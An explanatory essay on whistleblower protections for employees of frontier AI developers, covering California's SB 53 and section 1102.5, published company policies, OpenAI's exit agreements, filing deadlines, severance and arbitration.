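The best-known whistleblowers in technology gave documents to journalists. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* opens with a newspaper publishing internal files from a whistleblower, then mentions Frances Haugen of Facebook and Edward Snowden, the National Security Agency contractor. An engineer who has only heard "whistleblower" used for people like them has little reason to apply it to herself.

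A journalist who worked on Snowden's documents says almost all of his sources had tried an official internal channel before they came to him. AIWI found the same pattern in six named AI and technology cases. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking questions inside Google about a censored search engine for China before he resigned. The public usually hears about such people only after they have left or spoken out, and rarely hears about the internal complaint, which may have been the part the law protected.

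The engineer's legal position is also hard for her to recognise because reporting missing tests is a routine part of an evaluator's work. The email may have been one of ten she sent that morning. California protects reports made as part of someone's job, but she sees nothing in her ordinary work to suggest that this email has legal consequences.

The law itself is another reason insiders recognise their position late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that American protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of the leading models. Experts overlooked section 1102.5 when drafting the report, so it is understandable that an engineer who has never studied employment law would overlook it too.

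### Who has to receive a notice

SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights and responsibilities under its whistleblower section. The text on FindLaw gives two ways. One is to keep a notice posted in the workplace at all times, give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to those who work remotely. The other is to send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that each acknowledges it.

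A developer must decide which employees the act covers before it knows whom to notify. If it takes a narrow view, an information security engineer may never receive the notice, even though a court might later decide that the act covered her. A salesperson will not receive it either, although section 1102.5 protects her if she reports a breach of the developer's safety framework.

Insiders in California and New York should see a general notice of their rights at work. Labor Code section 1102.8 requires California employers to display a list of workers' whistleblower rights in large type, with the number of the attorney general's hotline. Under the state's model notice, a worker who makes a report to someone with authority over her can be a whistleblower. New York employers must also post a notice about section 740 of that state's Labor Law.

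An engineer at a California company may have walked past a poster every day that correctly describes her legal position. But the poster is easy to ignore, and it will not mention AI models or safety frameworks. The annual notice under SB 53 is more likely to work because each covered employee has to acknowledge it. It would work better if it included an example, such as an email to a manager about a test that the company promised and then skipped.

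### What OpenAI promises its staff

An engineer might also look for her rights in company policies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the fullest one that a frontier developer has published. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, and forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith.

OpenAI divides concerns into two types. "Misconduct" includes breaches of law or company policy. Staff can report it to a manager, the personnel, legal or compliance teams, or an anonymous line. "AI Safety Concerns" include any good-faith worry that a model could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI says these are often best raised through "normal business channels".

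The company handles the two types differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, investigates credible allegations and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team works with experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, but the process is "not considered a formal investigation".

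If the engineer worked at OpenAI, her email could count as either a safety concern or a report of misconduct. The policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, as an example of a safety concern. But SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and breaking the law is misconduct. She would have a stronger claim to a formal investigation if she added that skipping the test appears to break SB 53.

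In the main text, OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff for internal reports, and mentions outside authorities and SB 53 in a separate passage on external reporting. It does not tell staff there that a statute may protect a report to a manager. A reader could easily conclude that her legal rights begin only when she contacts an outside authority. Adding the sentence "The law may also protect you when you raise a concern with your manager" would correct this.

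The definition of retaliation has an exception for "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs to be able to criticise poor work, but many retaliation cases, including Baig's and Gruendel's, depend on whether the criticism was honest.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its rules for managing catastrophic risks. It leaves other misconduct to policies that were not public at the time. According to AIWI, reports go to the executive responsible for the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic posted an updated version on 24 March 2026.

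Anthropic tells its staff more about legal protection than OpenAI does. Its policy has a section on "protected activity" in which the company says it considers internal reports of such breaches legally protected. AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic had in mind. In California, SB 53 and section 1102.5 would be the obvious candidates, at least where the breach also violates the framework the company publishes under SB 53.

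Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). For Google, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) cites the company-wide code of conduct, which forbids retaliation against workers who report possible violations but is not about AI safety.

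xAI has published a few sentences on the subject in its safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. Employees can anonymously report concerns about noncompliance, "with protections from retaliation". The company also says that they have whistleblower protections for telling government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". That is true as far as it goes, but an xAI engineer in California does not need an imminent threat or a government agency to be a whistleblower. She can report a broken framework to her manager.

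### A promise and a right

A company policy can cover far more than the law does. OpenAI's policy covers a freelance red-teamer who warns the company about a dangerous but lawful model, but section 1102.5 and SB 53 probably do not. If OpenAI ended her contract because of the warning, it would break its own policy, and she might have no way to get compensation.

AIWI explains that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they state that they do and the employment contract does not take those rights away. In California, a court can sometimes treat an employer's policies and practices as an implied promise not to dismiss people without good reason. But most technology workers sign a contract stating that either side can end the job at any time, and an express term like that usually overrides an implied promise.

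The policy can still help a worker who has a statutory claim. If the policy names managers as a channel for concerns, the company can hardly argue that she told the wrong person. If it required her manager to pass the concern to the compliance team, a jury may question his failure to do so.

Some whistleblower advocates think staff should avoid internal channels altogether. The National Whistleblower Center warns that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest and have no duty to pass it to the government. AIWI cites figures showing that in certain groups of retaliation cases, more than 90 percent of workers had reported internally.

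The warning about lawyers is sound, but the percentage does not show that reporting internally is more dangerous. Suppose 90 of every 100 whistleblowers report internally and 10 report externally, and employers punish a fifth of each group. Then 18 of the 20 people punished, or 90 percent, reported internally, even though everyone faced the same risk. The engineer could still reduce her risk by talking to her own lawyer before she writes to her manager.

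### The campaign to publish company policies

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company staff, lawyers and academics. It asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to the people who make them. When the campaign began, only OpenAI had published a policy.

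AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company had responded with a cease-and-desist letter, but he would not say which. Meta and Alphabet did not answer the magazine's questions about publishing their policies.

Anthropic published its partial policy five months after the campaign began, and OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. In a preliminary review, AIWI judged that the new version significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. It is hard to know how much credit the campaign deserves, because OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received AIWI's comments, and SB 53, which also took effect in January, gave both companies another reason to act.

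AIWI also criticised OpenAI for leaving several of SB 53's requirements out of its policy, including monthly updates to people who report and a yearly notice of rights. The criticism about updates is fair, because a worker reading the policy would expect less than the act gives her. The missing notice matters less, because the act lets a developer either display the notice permanently or send it yearly, and OpenAI can do either without mentioning it in a public document.

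When a company publishes its whistleblowing rules, outsiders can compare it with other companies, and an engineer can read the rules at home without anyone knowing. At least one former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. An engineer considering a complaint would have good reason to avoid that training.

### How long a worker has to act

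A worker who learns late that a law protected her may have missed the deadline for her claim. The period normally starts with the retaliation, not when she made her report or learned about the law. Sarbanes-Oxley allows 180 days from the violation or from the day the worker "became aware" of it, but the violation is the retaliation, so learning about the statute later does not extend the deadline.

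Suppose the engineer sent her email on 2 December 2026 and the company dismissed her on 23 December. The table gives the last day she could act under each law, assuming she worked where that law applies and it covered her.

| Claim | Time limit | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: request for interim relief | 7 days after the job ends | 30 December 2026 |
| OSH Act section 11(c): complaint to the Labor Department | 30 days | 22 January 2027 |
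| Britain: unfair dismissal claim, old limit | 3 months, counting the day the job ends | 22 March 2027 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley: complaint to the Labor Department | 180 days | 21 June 2027 |
| Britain: unfair dismissal claim, new limit | 6 months, counting the day the job ends | 22 June 2027 |
| California: retaliation complaint to the Labor Commissioner | 1 year | 23 December 2027 |
| New York section 740: lawsuit | 2 years | 23 December 2028 |
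| California section 1102.5: lawsuit | 3 years | 23 December 2029 |

The new six-month British limit comes from the Employment Rights Act 2025. The government planned to introduce it in October 2026 at the earliest, and the start date and transitional rules determine which dismissals it covers. A British worker should assume she has three months unless a lawyer confirms she has six. She must also contact Acas, the public conciliation service, before bringing an ordinary claim.

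SB 53 sets no deadline for filing a claim. California generally allows three years for a claim based on a statute, so a court would probably apply that period. The state allows two years for a claim that a dismissal violated public policy.

If the engineer first spoke to a lawyer on 1 July 2027, she would be ten days too late to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint but would have almost two and a half years left to sue under section 1102.5. Delay therefore harms a Californian with a good state claim much less than a worker who depends on federal law. Devin Kim sued xAI almost nine months after his dismissal, which was well within California's limit but would have been too late for a first complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley. Paul Somers missed the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline.

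People can also get the starting date wrong. Under federal employment law, the period usually begins when the employer tells a worker of its final decision, even if she stays for another two months. In California it begins when the job ends. If the company took the engineer off evaluations in January and dismissed her in September, she would have to count 180 days separately for each act.

Courts can extend some deadlines, but a worker can't rely on that. Not knowing the law is rarely enough to get an extension, and a federal deadline usually keeps running while the company finishes an internal appeal. A worker has a better argument if the employer failed to provide a required notice. Federal courts have sometimes given extra time for that reason in discrimination cases, and a covered employee who never received SB 53's notice could ask for the same.

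### Conversations that nobody wrote down

Some of the harm from late recognition happens before any deadline begins. Suppose the engineer had raised the missing test in a corridor instead of by email. If she knew the conversation could be protected activity, she would probably put it in writing that afternoon, with a message such as "As I said earlier, we promised this test in our framework." If she saw it as an ordinary chat about work, she would have no reason to write it down.

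Six months later, her manager may honestly remember her asking about the schedule and not about a broken promise. She would have trouble proving that he knew about her report or that she believed at the time that the company was breaking the law. A colleague who overheard them might help, but that colleague may still work for the company.

Secretly recording her manager is risky because California generally makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone taking part. A dated note of what each person said is weaker evidence than a recording, but it is lawful and much better than a memory reconstructed a year later.

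Company messages can disappear too, because many businesses automatically delete chats after a set period. An employer has to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A lawyer's letter in the week after the dismissal makes that expectation hard to deny. If the letter arrives a year later, the chats may already be gone.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

A worker may also sign away rights before she knows she has them. OpenAI's exit agreements are the best-known example in AI. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, OpenAI asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, although he risked losing vested equity worth about $2 million, or 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI.

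*Vox* reported on the agreements in May 2024. In two cases it reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, leaving very little time to find a lawyer and understand a complicated contract. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and promised to release former staff from the terms. AIWI cites a post on the online forum LessWrong claiming that more than 500 people had signed and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. Others may have been released too, since most people released from a contract have no reason to announce it.

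In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. According to Wilson and colleagues, they alleged that the company made staff give up money Congress intended for whistleblowers and get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. One whistleblower told the *Washington Post* that the contracts discouraged "talking to federal regulators", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

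A company can have a policy that allows reports to regulators and a contract that makes people afraid to make them. A former employee who reads only the contract may stay silent even where the law lets her speak. The SEC's rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the agency penalised Monolith Resources, a private energy company, over separation agreements that made staff give up whistleblower awards.

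### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to accept open criticism and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed.

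The signatories understood a good deal about their legal position. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. This fairly described section 1102.5, and SB 53 did not yet exist.

They also complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking to anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They were concerned that internal complaints might achieve nothing, but the law can protect a complaint whether or not it is effective. Even in 2024, an employee in California who told a manager that the company was deceiving consumers about safety could have had a claim if the company punished her for it. The letter drew attention to the lack of protection for reporting conduct that is dangerous but legal, and it probably did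 less to inform insiders of the protection they already had.

### Severance and arbitration

Suppose the company dismisses the engineer and offers her three months' pay if she gives up all claims against it. At a salary of $300,000, that is $75,000. If she thinks she has no claim, it looks like free money. If she knows that her email was probably protected and that a year's lost pay alone would be worth $300,000, she may refuse or ask for much more.

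Courts generally enforce a release of existing claims if the worker signed it knowingly and voluntarily, even if she did not know about every statute involved. In California, under Civil Code section 1542, a general release does not cover claims that she does not know or suspect she has, if knowing about them would have materially affected the settlement. But standard severance agreements include a waiver of that section, and many workers sign without realising what it does. Sarbanes-Oxley bans waivers of the rights it grants, which gives a worker at a listed company another argument, though she would do better to raise it before she signs.

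Agreements to stay silent can last much longer than the severance pay. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, published a critical book about the company in 2025. Meta used an arbitration clause to get an order that stopped her from promoting it. According to the Future of Life Institute, a British member of Parliament said that she faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta responded that she had signed the non-disparagement agreement voluntarily. Her case was about public criticism, so it does not show that such a term could defeat a claim over a protected internal report.

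Arbitration moves a dispute from a public court to a private hearing with no jury and very limited rights of appeal. The privacy also makes it harder for other insiders to learn from the case. If an arbitrator decided that an email like the engineer's was protected, her former colleagues might never hear about it.

An arbitration agreement does not stop a California worker from complaining to the Labor Commissioner, who can investigate and sue the employer on the state's behalf. The engineer has only a year to make that complaint. If she learned about her rights in the second year, she could still bring her own claim under section 1102.5, but she might have to bring it in private arbitration.
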